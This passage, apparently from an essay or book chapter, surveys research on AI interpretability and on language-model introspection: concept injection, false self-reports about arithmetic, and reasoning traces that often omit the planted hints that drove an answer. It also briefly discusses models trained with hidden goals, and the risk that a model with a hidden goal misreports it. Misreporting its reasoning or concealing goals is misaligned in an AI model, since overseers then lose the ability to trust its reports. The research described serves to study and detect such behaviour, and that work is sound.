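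OpenAI researchers introduced such a test in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a hidden unit in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and asked it to describe briefly what the unit responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of a text. The researchers did this for all 307,200 hidden units in GPT-2 and scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Most descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Jing Huang and colleagues later examined the descriptions more strictly and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence. They also found little evidence that the units affected GPT-2's output as the descriptions implied.

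By 2026 researchers had better results with networks trained to be readable. A language model could usually describe the units in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer well enough to pick out the passages that activate them. Single weights were harder to describe. For most of the weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled, no machine-written rule passed their tests.

AI systems have also carried out whole investigations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked an AI agent to find a hidden goal they had trained into another model. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When another agent pooled the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers could calculate these rates because they knew the hidden goal. With an ordinary model, nobody would know for certain whether the agent had found everything.

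Even moderately reliable machine labels could save a great deal of work. If a model has ten million features and a person needs ten minutes to label each one, labeling them all would take that person more than 800 years of full-time work. Many copies of a language model could do it much sooner. No one could read all ten million labels, but people could look up the features that were active when the model gave a strange answer.

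Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it could widen as models grow. Automation could narrow the gap, since better models should also be better at explaining. But this will work only if explainers improve at least as fast as networks become harder to explain, and Pugh assumed that understanding would always fall behind complexity.

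### Explanations that nobody can follow

A machine might correctly explain a network in a way that no person could follow. Mathematicians have had a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, far too many for a reader to check by hand.

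In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to work out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. People can easily understand the method, which divides the possible colourings into about a million groups and rules out each of them. But no one can explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825, except by saying that the computer ruled out every case.

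A machine-checked proof that a model will never reveal a password could be impossible for anyone to follow. It would still be very useful, and people would have good reason to rely on it, but they would know no more than before about how the model works. The proof would give them grounds to accept its conclusion, but not something to reason with, which Beisbart requires of an explanation. If opacity means that *people* cannot explain a system, the model would still be opaque.

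An explanation that is unreadable now may become readable later. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced the number of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, although they still needed a computer. Even a long computer proof consists of small logical steps that a trained person could follow one by one. But it seems to lack a manageable number of intermediate claims, between the single steps and the final result, that would show how the proof works. An engineer with only a list of 3 billion transistors would have the same difficulty.

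A machine's explanation of a network might likewise have an intermediate level that uses concepts people could learn. An AI system could then help find that level and teach it, and people could test what they had learned by predicting how the network would respond to a change before they made it. If the explanation depended on concepts people could never learn, they could still use the machine to make predictions and check them, but they would be relying on the machine's understanding instead of their own.

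## What do language models know about their own workings?

People can also ask a language model how it works, without special tools. The model will nearly always produce a fluent answer. But its training text includes many passages in which people explain their own thinking, and it can imitate them whether or not its explanation matches what happened inside the network.

### What would count as introspection

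A person knows they are hungry without watching themselves, while everyone else has to infer it from the person's words, face or behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call privileged access. For a language model, introspection means a report on its internal state that depends on that state and not only on outside evidence.

A language model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. It may correctly write that it is a transformer because its developers trained it to, without drawing on its current state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for introspection besides accuracy. First, the state must cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Second, this influence must run inside the network, because a model that has just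 written three sentences about bread could infer from its own text that something is making it write about bread. Third, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, the report is true but may result only from that tendency. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets the third condition.

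Some apparent successes are inferences any reader could make. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reported a low temperature, which suggests that it was inferring the temperature from the kind of sentence. Barez and colleagues cite a later test in which models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

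### A wrong account of addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the best-known example of a false self-report. Researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly.

Together, the two paths determine the answer. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other path establishes that 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

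Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, so its explanations need not match its method. Circuit tracing misses much of what a model does, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The model might therefore have used a carrying step that the tracing missed. But its explanation left out both of the paths that the researchers did find, so it was at best very incomplete.

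### Why written reasoning is not a record

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model produces each word of this text through a full pass over its layers, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. The text does not describe the passes themselves, so it is closer to scratch paper than to a log of the computation.

A model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When they asked it for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

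Researchers can run a larger test by asking a question twice, once with a planted hint, such as a note that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39%. Those models are old now, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports that models acknowledge such hints in only a minority of cases.

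Written reasoning is probably more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can pick an option on a multiple-choice test in one pass and add a justification afterwards, but it may not be able to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. Barez and colleagues report some evidence that explanations become more faithful when the task requires reasoning.

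### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, looked for privileged access without examining the network's internals. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second letter or whether the answer would favour a short-term option. They then trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If those records contained everything the first model could learn about itself, the second should have predicted these properties equally well, but the first model did better.

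This suggests access to something beyond the records, but perhaps not to anything that would reduce opacity. A model could predict the second letter of its answer by working out the answer internally and then picking out that letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues considered this explanation themselves. A model that predicts itself this way is just running itself, which anyone with the weights can do. The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks. The training did not enable models to predict properties of long answers, and it did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge, such as a model's knowledge of its own tendency to agree with the user.

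Another possible explanation is that the first model might predict itself well just because what it finds natural to guess is also what it would do. A second model trained on different data has different habits, so it lacks this advantage. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove the advantage by comparing each model with others that were very similar to it.

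Song and colleagues tested introspection using grammar and word prediction, because a language model's knowledge of these can be measured directly. A model that has learned English grammar assigns a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to the same sentence with "is". Researchers can read off these probabilities and also ask the model which sentence is better. Two good models will agree on most such sentences, so the useful cases are those where their probabilities differ. If a model can introspect, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage across 21 open models, whose answers reflected knowledge of English rather than of themselves.

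These two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But together they leave little behavioural evidence that models have privileged access without special training.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey took a more direct approach and changed the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations on similar prompts about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for the concept. He then added it to the activations at one layer while the model processed a different text:

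h′ = h + α(a − b)

Here h is the list of activations that the text would normally produce, a is the list for the concept, b is the average, and α sets the strength. The model was told in its prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, and was asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word for it and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. If its false-alarm rate were above about 3%, at least one false alarm would probably have appeared in those trials, so guessing alone would not produce these results. Injection also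 didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, it wrote about the injected concept as if it were real, or produced garbled text.

Correctly naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks, because adding "bread" to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread" even without introspection. The more interesting question is whether the model can detect the change.

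### The apple problem

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, although they had only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. But the models named the right concept in at most about 14% and 13% of answers.

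The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The guesses were mostly unrelated to the planted concept, whereas one would expect related words, such as "ship" for "ocean", if the models had partial access to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without detecting what it is, and that they then make up the content.

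They also tried to separate naming from detection by making the model write the concept word earlier in the conversation. In Qwen, this raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of detection by up to 11.4. Naming gained more than detection at every layer they tested, in both models.

Their control questions are also a reason to be cautious about the detection results. With a concept injected at one of the better layers, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. When asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16.3% of coherent trials. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so the injection does not seem to produce only a general tendency to agree. But that tendency probably accounts for some of the detections.

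### How the reports come about

Researchers can partly trace how an injected concept leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Some features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features in earlier layers that suppress this default, and which features it activates depends on the concept. Naming the concept depends mostly on a different mechanism in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

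The ability to detect an injection appears late in training. Before its developers trained it to behave as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. The developers of another model, OLMo, have released copies from each stage of training. In OLMo, the ability first appeared during training that compared preferred answers with rejected ones. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

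A yes-or-no question makes such experiments hard to interpret, because an injection may push a model towards "yes". *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing the model ten labelled words and injecting a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers looked only at its first token, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

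| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that had worked best in earlier trials and kept only the 300 concepts that models had located most accurately. Still, random changes of the same size did not lead to correct answers, and neither did writing the concept word into the text without an injection.

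Zou and colleagues then copied the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change. In a later layer, one or two heads helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the attention of these heads to a different word, the model most often named that word instead. They could therefore make the model misreport its own state and explain how they had done it, but the model could not explain this itself.

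### Detecting an anomaly or observing a thought

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is introspection in a strong sense. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, and the internal state would cause them, but nobody would say the program was observing its own thoughts. For strong introspection, Singh and colleagues require a system to represent facts about its own representations, and they argue that accurate reports alone can't show that it does.

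Their main experiment added a third condition to the ordinary trials and the trials with an injection. In this condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but the researchers added nothing to the activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections. They still could not tell the two apart when the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer. So the models may respond to anything unusual, whatever its source.

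This objection is fair against the claim that models detect *injections*, but weaker against the claim that they detect something about their internal state, because a strange prompt changes that state too. A person who feels dizzy is aware of an internal state even if they can't tell whether illness or a fairground ride caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know where its states come from. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the state through an internal route and does more than translate the state into words.

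Who is right about the word hardly matters to the question of opacity. If a model reports only that something is unusual, people learn little about how it works, just as a smoke alarm can detect a real fire without showing what is burning or why.

Singh and colleagues have a stronger objection to a different kind of experiment. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations. The models learned to predict the labels for new descriptions, apparently by using their activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words, before any layer had processed them, and it predicted one kind of label at least as well as the models did. When they calculated labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would have scored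 by always giving the most common answer. These results suggest that the models had probably learned about the descriptions rather than about themselves.

### Training a model to report on itself

Models can report on their own workings much better than they do by default. Developers train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this training may also suppress accurate reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's activations. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. A low score in Lindsey's experiment is therefore poor evidence of what a model could report.

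Models can also describe habits they have acquired. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then described their code as insecure, although nobody had trained them to do so. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. When choosing between two flats, for example, a model might have to give a sunny room three times the weight of a short commute. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually prefer. But as the researchers acknowledged, a model might be reporting facts about its preferences that it stored in training, without observing how it makes a particular choice.

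In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report the activation of a single unit at a given word, which can be measured directly to check the report. On new text, the reports agreed closely with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the activation with a random number while the model was running, and in most cases the report didn't reflect the new value. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that normally go with it.

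Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and they largely fixed it by including overwritten values in the training. The model had to minimise

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on inserted values)

plus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. The number w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. After this training the reports mostly followed the inserted values, and they also became more accurate on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The ability extended to words in positions that the researchers had not trained on, but not to other units or other layers.

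With this training, people would also be learning about a slightly different model from the one they started with. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the ordinary training, without overwritten values, in which the model read the text with its original weights and used the adjusted weights only to write the report. The reports then failed to follow inserted values at any layer. The information apparently does not reach the part that writes the report unless training changes the network being reported on.

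Other researchers train a separate copy of a model to explain the original's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, a copy of the same model usually does this better than a different model, which suggests that a network already contains much of what it needs to interpret its own activations. But they also cite findings that explainers can pass common tests without access to the activations, and that such tools did not improve predictions of how models would behave in altered situations over reading transcripts alone.

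It's also unclear which internal states a model could ever put into words. According to Zou and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and others characterised in 2026 which representations a model can verbalise at all. Macar and colleagues found that in Gemma, concepts the model could verbalise more easily tended to lie further along a direction associated with successful detection.

### People also invent reasons

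Language models, like people, can give plausible but false accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the feel, but no one mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

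Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of outsiders who had only read about the situation, much as Binder and colleagues compared two models. The two groups often gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, so people often explained themselves no better than outsiders did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about why anyone would behave that way. They thought people know what they are attending to, feeling or planning, but have little access to the processes that lead to their judgements.

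In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, participants readily explained a choice they had not made, and sometimes cited details, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

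Lindsey ran a similar experiment on language models. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer, then asked whether it had meant to write that. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So it seems to have used its earlier activations, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own. This doesn't mean the model introspects better than people do, because "bread" was out of place in the conversation, while the swapped faces were fairly similar.

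Lederman and Mahowald compare the apple guesses to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something has happened comes with an invented story about what it was. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning against drawing conclusions from false self-reports. Researchers have explained much about human vision and memory through experiments, even though nobody can observe these processes in themselves. Similarly, a network's inability to explain how it adds doesn't prevent researchers from explaining it, and in that case they had already done so.

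### Checking what a model reports

Barez and colleagues recommend testing self-reports in four ways. Researchers can change the factor the model says it relied on and see whether the output changes, compare the report with the results of other interpretability methods, ask the same question in different words, and check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

The addition example suggests that these tests are not equally useful. A model that has learned the schoolbook method from thousands of texts would probably describe it with great confidence every time, however the question was worded. That consistency would make the false report seem more credible. Researchers discovered the error only by examining the model's internal computations.

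Barez and colleagues suggest using self-reports to generate hypotheses and to decide what to examine first. They advise against relying on self-reports to show that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with one might misreport it. Training can help, since models trained to disclose hidden objectives that researchers planted have done so with high accuracy.

Models have some access to their internal states, and training improves it, but it is patchy and often inaccurate. This neither establishes a limit of principle nor rules one out. Barez and colleagues reasonably infer from the gains that some failures come from how developers train and question models. Further training might not remove all of them, since nobody knows how much of the mechanism a model could summarise. Researchers also need correct answers to train on. They can read the activation of a single unit off the network,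 but to train a model to explain why it gave one piece of advice and not another, they would already need the explanation they hoped to get from it.
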